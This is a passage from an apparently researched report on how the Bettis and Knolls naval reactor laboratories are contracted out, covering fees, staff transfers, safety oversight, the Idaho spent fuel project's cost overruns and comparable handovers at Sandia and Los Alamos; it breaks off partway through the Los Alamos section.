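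The announcement also meant the operator's parent might change again through a corporate sale, as at Knolls in 1993. Fluor had agreed not to replace Fluor Marine Propulsion as the operator without the Energy Department's written approval, but a buyer could have bought that company and left it in place. Fluor kept the business, and by late 2021 it was competing for more of the Energy Department's nuclear sites.

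The 2018 handover may have made the next one easier, because two companies now have experience of running both laboratories. Bechtel still works with Naval Reactors through its equipment company and would be the obvious challenger if it chose to bid again. But its knowledge of the laboratories will be ten years old by 2028, and if the government can choose only between Fluor and Bechtel, it will have less choice than it had in 1998.

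The contract's option clause limits it to ten years, not counting the transition, so Naval Reactors will need a new agreement by October 2028, with Fluor or another company. There is no public sign of a competition yet. If the next one follows the timetable of the last, the first notices would appear by November 2027 and the request for bids in January 2028. Naval Reactors could attract more bidders by starting sooner and offering the site tour and subcontracting figures that it withheld in 2018.

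## What does the contract let Naval Reactors decide, and what is left to the operator?

Naval Reactors decides what work Bettis and Knolls do, how much they may spend and how many people they may employ, and it has a large say in who manages them. The operator employs the staff, turns the government's objectives into detailed plans and carries them out, using its own judgment where it has no instructions. Its fee under the Energy Department's contract is usually less than 1 percent of the cost of the work.

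The 2008 contract with Bechtel sets out these terms most fully. The Department of Energy published it with its amendments up to March 2016. Fluor's 2018 contract has clauses under most of the same headings and adds several new ones.

### Direction of the work

The opening section of Bechtel's contract, the Department of Energy's *Supplies or Services and Prices/Costs* (2017), describes the work as "entirely in support of" the naval program. Bechtel needed the government's written approval before the laboratories did related work for anyone else. It could not have used Knolls for a project of its own, as General Electric had tried to do with the breeder reactor.

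In the same contract with the Department of Energy, Bechtel acknowledged that Naval Reactors "provides technical and administrative direction and approval for all work". Rickover's engineers had no such formal power in the 1950s, but contractors came to treat their suggestions as orders. By 2008 this authority was in writing, and Fluor's contract also has a clause on general direction and control.

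The contracting officer, the official who can legally commit the government, had to approve the operator's work plans. H. A. Cardinali, who signed the 2008 contract as contracting officer, also managed Naval Reactors' laboratory field office. The operator therefore usually went to Naval Reactors for government approval, not to a separate purchasing department.

The contract also limited what Naval Reactors could do informally. Naval Reactors' instructions had to be consistent with the contract, and only designated contracting officers could change a term, waive a requirement or accept substandard work. An engineer at headquarters could argue a technical point by telephone but could not excuse the operator from an obligation. Both sides confirmed that they had made no informal commitments, in contrast to the "spirit of partnership" in the Westinghouse contract of 1949.

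To direct the work, Naval Reactors has to know what is happening, so the operator had to report promptly on technical progress and problems, important personnel matters, lawsuits and questions from the press. It also had to give Naval Reactors access to its staff, its audits and its critiques, which are meetings where staff work out what went wrong after a mishap. Naval Reactors can therefore question the engineers who prepared a contractor's advice, while most customers see only the final version. If Naval Reactors knows which engineers to ask, that makes it harder for a company to soften bad news.

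### Ceilings on money and staff

The 2008 contract required the operator to stay within Naval Reactors' limits on capital purchases, training, travel and overtime. Naval Reactors also set ceilings on the number of employees and decided how the operator could allocate them. A company that thought Bettis needed another hundred engineers had to persuade Naval Reactors before hiring them.

Fluor works under similar limits. The Department of Energy's *Award/Contract*, a September 2019 amendment to Fluor's contract, includes part of the funding clause. The department can add money by written notice without Fluor's agreement, and Fluor must stay within the spending ceilings in the department's financial plans. Fluor must give warning when money is running low, but does not have to continue the work at its own expense if the money runs out. The amendment reduced funding by $315,796.12 on a contract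 to which the department had by then committed $2.26 billion.

The controls extend to small sums. Under the personnel rules in a 2018 Department of Energy contract amendment, Fluor could spend up to $250,000 a year on long-service awards and $200 on each retirement award. It needed approval to pay an employee more than $1,000 for damaged belongings. An engineer whose invention received a patent was entitled to $300. The government sets these limits because a company whose costs are reimbursed has little reason of its own to economize.

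The operator has more freedom in purchasing, but less than its budget suggests. The contracting officer must approve its purchasing procedures, and the operator needs authorization to subcontract any of the laboratories' own work. According to a Department of Energy contract amendment, Fluor expected to have $833.7 million available for subcontracts in fiscal year 2020. It planned to commit $283.1 million of this to major program suppliers, such as the reactor manufacturer BWX Technologies and the submarine builder Electric Boat, leaving about $550 million for competitive subcontracts.

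### Who may manage the laboratories?

Bechtel agreed to recruit young professionals and train them "with the intent of filling all key management positions from within" the program. It could appoint outsiders to these positions only in exceptional cases and with the contracting officer's prior approval. It also had to consult the contracting officer before moving people from the naval program to other parts of the company.

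The 2018 contract has a modified version of this personnel clause. Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Management Plan* (2018), which is part of the contract, promises "zero-tolerance" for poaching laboratory staff. The list of key positions is several pages long. Managers in these positions need the contracting officer's approval for unpaid personal leave, and the general manager cannot take any.

A company that wins the contract to run Bettis and Knolls mostly has to choose senior managers from people who have made their careers in the naval program. This protects the laboratories from a parent company that might send in executives loyal to its other businesses, and it lets the engineering continue through a handover.

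Promoting from within also has a drawback, since managers who have answered to Naval Reactors for twenty years may find it difficult to tell Naval Reactors that it is wrong, and few of their colleagues will have seen the work done differently. The rules on independent technical judgment protect the laboratory's advice from the parent company, but promoting from within does nothing to make that advice more independent of Naval Reactors, and may make it less so.

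### What the company may not take away

Bechtel could use information from the laboratories only for work under the contract, unless the contract or the contracting officer allowed otherwise. The restriction covered both data the laboratories developed and data the government supplied. When the contract ended, Bechtel had to return classified material unless it got permission to keep it, and it could not keep enriched uranium or plutonium at all.

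The 2018 contract also restricts private use of data. Fluor has a commercial interest in reactors, and in its bid it mentioned its partnership in NuScale, a company developing small civilian reactors. Without the restriction, the government could have paid for research that helped one civilian reactor company against its competitors. Engineers who moved to other parts of Fluor would still know what they had learned at the laboratories, which is one reason for also controlling staff transfers.

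Bechtel also had to submit promotional material about the work for approval at least eight weeks before releasing it, including any advertisement that linked the company's products or factories to naval reactors. The rule applied for twenty years from the date of the contract.

### The parent's guarantee

As in 1998, the parent had to guarantee its subsidiary's performance. The 2008 contract was not binding until the parent had given this guarantee in a form that satisfied the Energy Department.

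The Department of Energy kept the guarantee in 2018 and gave the requirement for a separate company its own clause. Both contracts name an executive above the operator whom the government can contact about poor performance. Fluor's contract adds that this person should sign the guarantee and have sole authority within the parent company for the operator's performance. It also allows the department to contact any director who oversees the operator.

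The 2008 contract also gave the government some protection against a change in the parent's ownership. Bechtel had to report changes in foreign ownership or influence, and send the contracting officer any change-of-control notice it had to file with the securities, trade or antitrust authorities. The government could terminate the contract if foreign control became a problem that the company could not or would not fix. Such a clause would cover a purchase like British Nuclear Fuels' share of the Westinghouse businesses. If two American companies merged, as Lockheed and Martin Marietta did, the government would get advance notice but could not terminate on grounds of foreign control.

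### The exemption from worker safety rules

Congress exempted the naval program's facilities from the Energy Department's worker health and safety regulations in the defense authorization act for 2003. The department's standard terms allow it to reduce a contractor's fee after certain failures in safety, environmental protection or the handling of secrets. Bechtel's 2008 contract applied the exemption to these terms, so worker safety failures could not trigger a reduction under them, but environmental and security failures could.

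Bechtel still had to support a safety management system that held managers accountable for protecting employees and the public. Fluor's statement of work has a separate heading for occupational safety and radiological controls that the 2008 version lacked, apparently because the government wanted to spell out these duties more fully.

The exemption leaves Naval Reactors with more authority over safety at these laboratories than the department's other offices. This avoids conflicting instructions from two regulators and lets the people who understand the reactors set the rules. But the office also sets the schedule and the budget. If it underestimates a risk to workers because it wants a test finished, the department's regulations do not provide an outside check.

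### What is left to the operator?

When the government gave no directions, Bechtel had to use its "best judgment, skill, and care". This gave Bechtel more freedom than the many approvals may suggest, because Naval Reactors cannot direct everything that nearly 8,000 people do.

If Naval Reactors approves a plan to test a new valve, the laboratory still decides which engineers run the test, how they set it up, whether to investigate an odd reading and when a doubt is serious enough to report. Naval Reactors can overrule any of these decisions, but only if it knows about them, so the operator's most important discretion is over problems that Naval Reactors hasn't yet noticed.

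The operator also hires and trains staff, maintains the buildings, manages subcontractors and negotiates with the unions, although it had to discuss its bargaining aims with the contracting officer first. The government did not have to reimburse money that the operator knowingly spent without a required approval. This gives managers a strong reason to ask permission when they are unsure, so they may use less freedom than the contract allows.

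The parent company exercises very little of this judgment. In its management plan, Fluor promised a "hands off" approach and said it would provide corporate experts and systems only when the laboratories asked and Naval Reactors agreed. The plan also left hiring decisions to the laboratories. In practice, the operator's judgment is mainly that of the general manager and the engineers, most of whom stay when another company wins the contract.

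### How the staff move to a new company

When Rickover retired, nobody knew whether thousands of engineers at General Electric and Westinghouse would agree to work for someone else. Later contracts addressed this by making the change of employer as uneventful as possible.

The new operator begins by offering a job to every employee of the old one. Fluor planned to run the handover as a 90-day project. It would prepare the offer letters before it knew whether it had won the contract, so that the contracting officer could approve them quickly. These rules don't cover subcontractors' staff, who stay with their employers while the new operator takes over the subcontracts.

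Employees transfer to the new company on the day it becomes responsible for the work. In 2008 Bechtel had to give them the same base pay and benefits they had at the end of the handover period, and protect their pay for at least the first year. Fluor promised the same base pay but "comparable" benefits, which left slightly more room for changes.

Employees also keep their length of service and unused leave. An engineer who had worked at Knolls for twelve years under Lockheed Martin joined Bechtel in 2009 with twelve years of service.

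Pensions are more complicated because a plan has obligations to retired employees as well as current ones. The new operator becomes the sponsor of the existing plans, legally responsible for running them, and members stay in the same plans. Under the 2008 contract, Bechtel had to keep these plans separate from those for its work outside the Energy Department's cost-reimbursed contracts. When it left, it had to transfer the plans to its successor as the contracting officer directed. If there had been no successor, Bechtel would have remained the sponsor, and the government would have reimbursed it for the cost of following the government's instructions.

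Employees who move to a new operator receive no severance pay, because their jobs remain substantially the same. Under the 2008 terms, employees also received none if they refused the new operator's offer or had an offer from the departing operator's parent or another of its companies.

The government continued to supervise pay after the handover. The contracting officer had to approve individual pay decisions for anyone earning more than $115,000 a year in total. If benefits were worth over 5 percent more than those at comparable employers, the operator had to submit a plan to correct this. The EPA's recent figures for Bettis imply average wages of about $145,000, so a threshold still set at $115,000 would now cover a large part of the staff.

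These terms work well when the operator changes, but they cannot keep people who want to leave for other reasons. An engineer can still accept a better offer from a civilian reactor company, and the pay ceilings may make it difficult for the operator to match it.

### How the fee works

The Energy Department calculates the fee in three steps each year:

1. The department and the operator agree on a fee base, the amount of work on which the operator can earn a fee. If they cannot agree, the contracting officer decides, and the operator can appeal.
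2. The department applies its fee schedule for research and development to that base, which gives the maximum fee.
3. It multiplies the maximum by the fee discount factor from the operator's bid.

In fiscal year 2013, the fifth contract year, Bechtel's fee was $7,429,475, about 0.72 percent of the work's estimated cost of $1,025,068,000. Bechtel's discount factor set its fee at 82.5 percent of the maximum, so the maximum fee must have been about $9.0 million. At Fluor's discount factor of 50 percent, the fee would have been about $4.5 million, or 0.44 percent of the estimated cost, and the government would have saved about $2.9 million.

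The table shows Bechtel's fees under the Energy Department's contract. The 2009 figures cover only the eight months after Bechtel took over, and the 2016 figures depended on expected funding.

| Fiscal year | Estimated cost (millions) | Fee (millions) | Fee as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $487.2 | $5.56 | 1.14% |
| 2010 | $761.3 | $6.99 | 0.92% |
| 2011 | $979.6 | $7.27 | 0.74% |
| 2012 | $1,043.4 | $6.99 | 0.67% |
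| 2013 | $1,025.1 | $7.43 | 0.72% |
| 2014 | $934.2 | $7.70 | 0.82% |
| 2015 | $963.9 | $7.82 | 0.81% |
| 2016 | $977.5 | $7.85 | 0.80% |

The fee did not follow the budget closely. In 2014 the estimated cost fell by 9 percent, but the fee rose by almost 4 percent.

Fluor's fee was $5,315,107 in its first year and $5,159,304 in its second. At Fluor's discount factor of 50 percent, these imply maximum fees of about $10.6 million and $10.3 million. With Bechtel's discount factor, the first year's fee would have been about $8.8 million. The department had estimated the cost of Fluor's first five years at $8.5 billion, an average of $1.7 billion a year, so the fee each year was about 0.3 percent of the expected cost.

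Between Bechtel's fifth year and Fluor's first, the yearly cost estimate rose by about two-thirds, but the maximum fee rose only 18 percent. At Fluor's discount factor, the fee increase came to about $1.20 for each additional $1,000 of estimated cost. Changes in the fee base or schedule could account for some of the difference, but Fluor appears to have very little to gain from a larger program.

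All these figures exclude the Navy's contract, which has its own fixed fee, as ExchangeMonitor noted when reporting the June 2026 award. Fluor's total income from the laboratories is therefore higher.

### Why would a company want the work?

Five million dollars a year is not much for a corporation with billions in revenue, and some of it has to cover unreimbursed costs. The 2008 contract did not reimburse the parent's general overhead, and the parent's headquarters needed approval to charge the laboratories more than $50,000 for any one item. The parent also had to pay any costs that the government disallowed.

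The company, however, has to invest very little. The government owns the sites and advances the money to run them, so the parent does not have to finance the payroll or build a factory. Under both contracts, the government also indemnifies the company against nuclear accidents. A small fee can be a good return on a small investment when the contract may last ten years.

The parent company probably does not seek the contract to get work for its other companies. Fluor expected to place only about $100,000 in subcontracts with its affiliates in fiscal year 2020, out of more than $800 million.

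Reputation is a better explanation. In its bid for the naval laboratories, Fluor cited its work at Hanford, Savannah River and the department's Idaho site as evidence that it could manage pensions, recruit engineers and build nuclear facilities. It could cite Bettis and Knolls in the same way when competing for other government sites, even if it needs permission to advertise the work. Fluor also proposed to help the laboratories recruit young scientists and to consider rejected candidates for its other businesses, which would modestly benefit a company that needs nuclear engineers.

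General Electric had hoped to use Knolls to develop civilian power reactors at the government's expense. The present contract rules out most of that benefit. This helps protect the laboratories' independence but probably discourages companies whose main interest is technology.

### What leverage does a fixed fee give?

The Energy Department uses money more directly to influence the operators of its other laboratories. *Performance and Other Incentive Fees*, part of the contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory, a science laboratory on Long Island, sets a maximum performance fee of $7.5 million for fiscal year 2026. The department can pay less if the operator has a disappointing year. Naval Reactors cannot reduce Fluor's fixed fee merely because a design was late or a report was poor.

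A good argument for giving up that power is that a company whose fee depends on an annual grade has a reason to focus on whatever the government measures and to play down its mistakes. Under a fixed fee, admitting a flaw in a pump design does not reduce what the company earns that year. Naval Reactors depends on hearing about such flaws early, and it already directs the work closely enough to correct many problems without changing the fee.

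Naval Reactors can still penalize the operator financially. It can deduct disallowed costs from the fee if the operator does not repay them within fifteen days, and it can reduce the fee for serious environmental or security failures. Under the 2008 contract, it could also use its assessments of the operator's performance to decide future work and budgets. That power matters more to the laboratories' managers than to the parent company.

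Naval Reactors' strongest financial threat is to let the contract end. If the government had declined the five-year option that began in 2023, Fluor would have lost about $26 million in Energy Department fees, at the rate of its first two years. It would also have lost its Navy fees if the Navy contract had ended too. A public rejection could also have hurt its bids for other nuclear sites, where the contracts may be worth more. But Naval Reactors can use this threat only every few years, and it needs another company willing to take over on the same terms.

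## Did the laboratories' work or Naval Reactors' control change when the operator changed?

Nothing public shows that reactor engineering at Bettis or Knolls became better or worse because the operator changed. This is weak evidence that the handovers went well, since most of the information that would reveal a problem is classified or comes from Naval Reactors itself. The one large failure outsiders can see is a spent fuel building in Idaho, whose expected cost has risen 169 percent since Fluor took over. As for control, Naval Reactors can now choose its operator, which it could not do when General Electric sold Knolls. But it has fewer companies to choose from, and they bring less engineering of their own.

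The government does not appear to have ever replaced an operator for bad engineering, so there was little reason to expect a sharp improvement from any handover. General Electric chose to leave. GAO reported that the evaluators in 1998 counted Westinghouse's performance at Bettis as a major strength, but they still preferred Bechtel.

### Staff and labor relations

GAO (1991) counted about 2,400 employees at each laboratory, less than two years before General Electric left Knolls. Bechtel counted 2,900 at Bettis in 1999, and the two laboratories together now have nearly 8,000. We can't tell from these figures whether a handover caused employees to leave, because the counts are years apart and the later ones probably include outlying sites that GAO counted separately. The number of running prototypes also fell from seven in 1991 to one today, and each prototype needed supervisors and maintenance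 crews whichever company employed them.

In its 2008 bid, Bechtel reported a low rate of voluntary departures at Bettis. That figure is more useful, but it covers a period that began about four years after Bechtel arrived. Anyone who quit because of the handover had probably left by then.

Much less is public about strikes, layoffs and quarrels over benefits. GAO's 1991 review covered safety and secrecy rather than labor relations. The bids and contracts record what each new company promised its employees, but a contract would not mention a strike. A dispute was perhaps most likely after 2009, when Bechtel had to align the pay and benefits of two workforces. Union records and local newspapers from the months around each handover would need to be checked before concluding that those months were peaceful.

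### Safety before the first handover

The 1991 review is a good baseline for safety because GAO had full access. A House subcommittee had requested it after allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls. GAO wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting them to report problems after hours. It also took 57 air samples around the sites and read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 incident reports on the prototypes. It found no basis for the allegations and no evidence that anyone had exceeded the federal radiation limit of 5 rem a year since 1967.

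They did find one serious lapse. Over three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at Kesselring under the direction of Knolls, and airborne asbestos exceeded the federal limit. Naval Reactors convened a board of five of its own representatives, who blamed the way Knolls planned and controlled asbestos work. Knolls then modeled new asbestos controls on its radiation controls. General Electric remained the operator throughout, which shows that Naval Reactors could correct a bad practice without replacing the company.

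To measure the effect of a handover, someone would have to repeat this review afterward with the same access. GAO's 2024 and 2026 reports on the program covered construction and cleanup instead. Naval Reactors reports radiation exposures every year, but its own contractors monitor them. Environmental agencies inspect the sites for pollution, but the program is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and by the board that oversees safety at other defense nuclear sites.

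Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge the laboratories. GAO's staff did not think that Naval Reactors classified documents to hide problems, and they found unclassified reports of chemical spills and radioactive contamination. But they also found a classified report about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. Since even a minor accident like this was classified, outsiders are unlikely to hear about a flaw in a reactor design.

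Even a public record free of accidents would be weak evidence that a change of operator had not affected safety. By the time of GAO's review, the prototypes had run for 247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without an accident that damaged the fuel. Dividing three by that number, a statistical rule of thumb, gives a highest plausible rate of about 1.2 percent a year for such accidents. If the true rate was that high and a handover doubled it, a single prototype running for the eight years since Fluor arrived would still have about an 82 percent chance of avoiding an accident.

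### Comparing Bettis with Knolls

The decade from 1999 to 2009 is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of changing operators. Bettis passed from Westinghouse to Bechtel while Knolls stayed with Lockheed Martin, and both served the same customer with similar equipment. If, hypothetically, injuries had fallen over the decade by 40 percent at Bettis and 30 percent at Knolls, something common to both laboratories would probably explain 30 points of the fall at Bettis, and the change to Bechtel could explain at most the other 10.

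Comparing the periods before and after 1999 requires matching figures for both laboratories, and the public figures are far too incomplete for that. The EPA inspected Knolls and Kesselring seven times between January 1988 and June 1990, sometimes jointly with New York State, and reported two deficiencies. Federal and state inspectors visited Bettis and its Idaho site eight times over about the same period. Pennsylvania then issued one notice of violation, for groundwater pollution from old waste. These numbers are too small to compare and cover only years before the handover. The 43 notices that hurt Westinghouse's bid in 1998 can't be used for the comparison either, because they also covered the company's other sites.

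Even with good figures, comparing the two laboratories might not reveal an effect of changing the operator, because Naval Reactors supervised both. After the asbestos lapse at Knolls, Naval Reactors' Pittsburgh office considered whether Bettis needed a similar review and decided that recent checks at Bettis had already covered the same problems. If Bechtel had brought a better practice to Bettis, Naval Reactors would probably have told Knolls to copy it, removing the difference between the laboratories.

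In 2008, government officials who had watched Bechtel run Bettis for nine years chose it to run Knolls too, so they were presumably satisfied with its work. The competing bids may also have been weak.

The effects of the other handovers are harder to isolate. General Electric left Knolls as defense budgets were falling after the Cold War. Bettis is a poor comparison for Knolls after 2009, when Bechtel began running both laboratories and Bettis got a new contract and shared services. In 2018 both laboratories changed operators on the same day, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other.

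Reactor design continued through the last of these handovers. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, dates the start of work on the Columbia class to fiscal 2010, under Bechtel. It lists fiscal 2027, under Fluor, as the expected completion date for the department-funded part of the design. It does not give the original completion date, so it cannot be used to tell whether the change of company slowed the work.

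The same document warns that design skills have gone underused. The Columbia plant and the plant for the next attack submarine are 22 years apart, the longest gap between submarine plant designs in the program's history. If the laboratories' design work has weakened since 2018, lack of practice is as plausible a cause as Fluor's management.

### The spent fuel building in Idaho

Naval Reactors is building a new facility in Idaho to take over spent fuel handling from the Expended Core Facility, which is more than sixty years old and cannot unload full-length fuel from aircraft carriers. The project's detailed public record covers both Bechtel and Fluor. The table combines figures from the Department of Energy's budget request and GAO's review of the project, *Naval Reactors* (2024).

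| Estimate | Operator | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2014 budget | Bechtel | $1.45 billion | July to September 2022 |
| Fiscal 2016 budget | Bechtel | $1.65 billion | April to June 2025 |
| September 2018 baseline | Bechtel | $1.69 billion | April to June 2025 |
| October 2019 | Fluor | $2.06 billion | April to June 2026 |
| July 2021 | Fluor | $2.33 billion | April to June 2026 |
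| October 2022 | Fluor | $3.00 billion | July to September 2028 |
| May 2025 | Fluor | $4.53 billion | July to September 2031 |

The cost estimate rose by 16 percent under Bechtel and has risen by another $2.85 billion under Fluor. Completion slipped by almost three years under Bechtel and has slipped by more than six years under Fluor.

The comparison is unfair to Fluor in one important way, because Bechtel's years were mostly planning and design, and problems with concrete appear only once it is poured. Naval Reactors approved the baseline and the start of permanent construction on September 24, 2018, a week before Fluor took over. The final design was not complete until March 2021, so the price Fluor inherited was based on an unfinished design.

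Fluor blamed the first increase on a shortage of construction workers, and the second on the pandemic and unexpected ground conditions. It had been in charge for less than a year when it reported the first, so bad management by Fluor probably did not cause that one.

The later increases are harder to excuse, because Fluor's auditors saw the trouble early and its managers had still not ended it more than three years later. Fluor hired the engineering company Jacobs to manage construction, and in January 2022 Jacobs audited the concrete contractor and made 26 findings against its quality program. The foundation had cracked, and work stopped for about four months from February. Fluor had reported as early as April 2020 that the construction subcontractor was slow to fix quality problems. It reported much the same in September 2023, when some corrections were two years overdue.

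Keeping Bechtel might not have helped. Bechtel is the main construction contractor for a uranium plant at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. The construction magazine ENR reported that the expected cost of the plant's main building has grown from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, and that completion has slipped by six years. Large nuclear buildings often run late and over budget, and one overrun by each company is too little evidence to judge which builds better.

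The delay in Idaho affects the fleet and the laboratories. Unprocessed carrier fuel is accumulating at the site, and officials told GAO they will need until the early 2040s to process it. The project accounts for $692 million of the $2.39 billion the Department of Energy has requested for Naval Reactors in fiscal 2027. The department also acknowledges that a decade of infrastructure spending forced it to cut longer-term technology development.

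### Who investigated the overruns?

Naval Reactors relied on Fluor to explain why Fluor's project was late. Naval Reactors officials said that Fluor employees from outside the project had supported the reviews, but GAO found that project management staff had signed all of them. Department of Energy rules require an independent analysis when a project exceeds its baseline. Naval Reactors has permission to follow its own versions of these rules, which date from 2011 and 2013 and omit this requirement. The gap therefore existed under Bechtel, before the operator changed.

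Outside scrutiny declined after the handover. The Pentagon's cost assessment office reviewed the project's cost estimate in 2018, but nobody updated that review for the next three revisions. For the third revision, Naval Reactors also skipped an analysis of how likely the project was to finish on time. Officials said this was because the fleet's needs had determined the completion date.

Naval Reactors officials told GAO that they supervised the contractors intrusively and did not need outsiders to do it. NNSA accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but considered two of them already done, the independent cost analysis and the independent quality assessment. GAO disagreed, and in spring 2026 it still listed all six as open, although its progress notes dated from November 2024.

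In 1986, by contrast, Naval Reactors sent its own board to investigate the asbestos at Kesselring. This may not mean that it controlled General Electric more tightly than it controls Fluor, because its control seems to depend more on the type of work than on the company doing it. Handling asbestos resembles the radiation work that Naval Reactors has always policed, but constructing a 213,000-square-foot building does not. The pension deficit that Westinghouse left at Bettis also arose outside reactor engineering.

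Cleanup supports this view. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) reports that in 2019 Naval Reactors arranged for the Office of Environmental Management, another part of the Department of Energy, to carry out its large demolition projects. That office demolished the S1W prototype in Idaho for about $117 million. Naval Reactors had estimated roughly $870 million, adjusted for inflation, the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor reported.

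Some of the difference may come from a poor estimate rather than cheaper work. Because the saving came soon after Fluor arrived, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly give Fluor the credit. Naval Reactors had given a job it did not do well to specialists, and it did not need to replace the laboratories' operator to do that.

### What Naval Reactors gained

When General Electric sold Knolls in 1993, Naval Reactors could accept or resist the buyer. In the three competitions since 1998, the government has written the terms and companies have competed to meet them. Bechtel and Fluor both won contracts that Naval Reactors could have given to the company already doing the work, or in 2008 to a rival. In Rickover's time, General Electric and Westinghouse never faced the risk of losing their contracts to another company in a competition.

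The competitions also changed the type of company that won, favoring parent companies that would not interfere with the laboratory's technical advice. General Electric had promoted its own reactors, whereas Bechtel and Fluor had no naval reactor design to promote.

The change in fees is weaker evidence that Naval Reactors gained control. Fluor's lower fee discount factor saved the government about $3.5 million, compared with Bechtel's, in Fluor's first year under the Energy Department's contract. The cost of the spent fuel project has since grown by $2.85 billion, more than 800 times that saving. The lower bid did not necessarily cause the overrun, but the fee is clearly a small part of what an operator can cost the government. A lower fee also means the operator loses less if the government takes the contract away.

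Naval Reactors also had much of its power before the competitions, as its response to the asbestos lapse under General Electric shows. The competitions gave it a way to remove the operating company, but it already directed most of what the company did.

### What it lost, and where control moved

The threat to replace the operator has become less convincing because one company now runs both laboratories and fewer companies bid, although Bechtel's defeat in 2018 shows that the threat was still real.

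The later parent companies had less engineering depth than the earlier ones, a change that is easier to overlook. General Electric and Westinghouse designed and made heavy machinery, whereas Bechtel and Fluor mainly build and manage large projects. In 1998 the evaluators considered Bechtel's limited research experience only a minor weakness.

That was reasonable for an established laboratory, and a parent company with no reactor designers of its own is unlikely to push a design it favors. But such a company also has few people who could tell Naval Reactors that one of its ideas is wrong. The engineers who can do that now work mostly at the laboratories, and their careers depend on Naval Reactors' approval.

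Competition has little direct effect on these engineers, because nearly all of them will work for the next company if Fluor loses the contract in 2028. The threat of replacement may make the parent company more attentive, but it gives Naval Reactors no extra power over a laboratory department that has fallen into bad habits. Naval Reactors needs its own staff, with enough knowledge to notice those habits, to correct them.

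The size of that staff therefore matters at least as much as the choice of operator. In 1991 Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at headquarters and in the field reviewing reactor designs, and its field offices carried out 919 formal safety and environmental audits in three years, about six a week. In fiscal 2025 the Department of Energy paid for an average of 230 federal employees at Naval Reactors, although 246 were approved. The two counts may not be comparable, because the 1991 count probably includes engineers on the Navy's payroll. The department has asked for more money to fill the vacancies, so it evidently considers the present number too low.

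The government could have used its main threat, replacing the operator, in 2023, when the first five years of Fluor's Energy Department contract ended. By then the Idaho project was on its third revised baseline, and in July Fluor had reported that it would need a fourth. The department extended the contract anyway. It may have been pleased with the reactor work, which matters more than the Idaho project, or it may have thought that changing companies during construction would make things worse, in which case the project's problems helped Fluor keep the contract.

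Naval Reactors will soon face a similar problem with a second building in Idaho, where spent fuel will be examined. It expects the building to cost $3.2 billion. *Amentum Books $85M Navy Nuclear Infrastructure Contract* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the engineering company Amentum won a contract of up to three years in July 2026 to design new examination facilities there. Fluor's contracts run out in September 2028, probably while Amentum is still at work. This time Naval Reactors plans to finish the design before it approves a price and starts construction in early 2030. Unlike Fluor, which had a week, a new operator would have more than a year to look for faults in the plans.

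## Have changes of operator gone as smoothly at other government laboratories?

Some have, but others have been costly or slow. The Energy Department uses the same form of contract at its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. Sandia National Laboratories has changed operators twice with little visible trouble. The 2006 change at Los Alamos added large costs and abruptly cut workers off from their old employer's benefits. At the Y-12 and Pantex weapons plants, the department took more than six years to install a new operator and later failed to replace it on schedule. The form of contract alone therefore cannot explain the naval laboratories' record.

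### Sandia

AT&T began running Sandia, which engineers and tests nuclear weapons, in 1949. It took the job at President Harry Truman's request and worked without profit or fee, according to Furman's *Establishing the Legal Framework for the Interaction of Science, Government, and Industry*. In May 1992 the company announced that it wanted to leave. The Cold War was over, and AT&T preferred to concentrate on telecommunications, according to a 1993 magazine article from the American Institute of Physics. General Electric likewise chose to give up Knolls, but it found its own buyer, while AT&T let the government choose its successor.

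In July 1993 the department picked Martin Marietta over the research organization Battelle to run Sandia. AIP reported that the main reason was the company's pledge of $9.5 million of its own money for a fund to commercialize Sandia's inventions. Such a fund would have been of little use at Bettis or Knolls, where the operator cannot freely use the laboratories' data for other purposes.

Martin Marietta's first-year fee was $10.3 million, about 0.8 percent of Sandia's $1.3 billion budget. A 2014 extension guaranteed the operator $25 million a year (Jacobson 2014, *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*).

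Sandia's director, Albert Narath, stayed on because Martin Marietta insisted on it, though the new deputy director came from the company. When Sandia's staff newspaper announced the contract award in *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993), some of the laboratory's 8,700 employees asked about layoffs, union contracts and early retirement. Martin Marietta and the department were still negotiating benefits two months before the takeover.

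Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor* describes the laboratory's change of operator as "marked by continuity", though this is Sandia's own assessment. Its president acknowledged in 1998 that Sandia had been shrinking, but other Energy Department sites were shrinking too, so the new operator was probably not the main cause.

The department then extended the contract without competition until 2017. In 2014 its inspector general reported on Sandia's alleged lobbying for another extension. *Nuclear Contractor Used Taxpayer Dollars to Lobby for Taxpayer Dollars* (2014), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a Sandia official's email from that report. According to the email, the laboratory had also used its operating money to win the 1998 and 2003 extensions. The handover had gone well, but by this account the new operator spent public money to avoid the next competition.

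That competition finally came in 2016 and drew four bids, including one from the Lockheed Martin subsidiary already running Sandia. A Honeywell subsidiary won without a protest and took over in May 2017 after a four-month transition. The new contract had a lower management fee and reduced the pool for staff bonuses to 2.5 percent of payroll within three years, which accounted for the $16 million in savings that NNSA reported to Congress. NNSA officials told the reviewers that they had not wanted to emphasize where the savings came from.

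NNSA checked safety incidents, security incidents and deliveries before and during the competition and found no disruption, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contracting* (2018). These measures are better than anything public about the naval handovers, but NNSA was reviewing its own competition and reported only four months after the new company started.

### Los Alamos

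The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943. In July 2004 the laboratory's director suspended operations over safety and security concerns. Those problems, along with financial ones, led the department to put the contract out to bid, according to the American Physical Society (APS 2006). In December 2005 the department chose a consortium of the university, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group. The consortium beat a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*.

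The transition at Los Alamos took about five months and cost about $13 million. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007) found little wrong with how the department had managed it. The auditors were more concerned about the problems the new operator had inherited. Before taking over, the consortium inspected the site and listed 58 existing problems, in areas such as fire protection, computer security and the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. One cleanup project would cost an estimated $1.7 billion.

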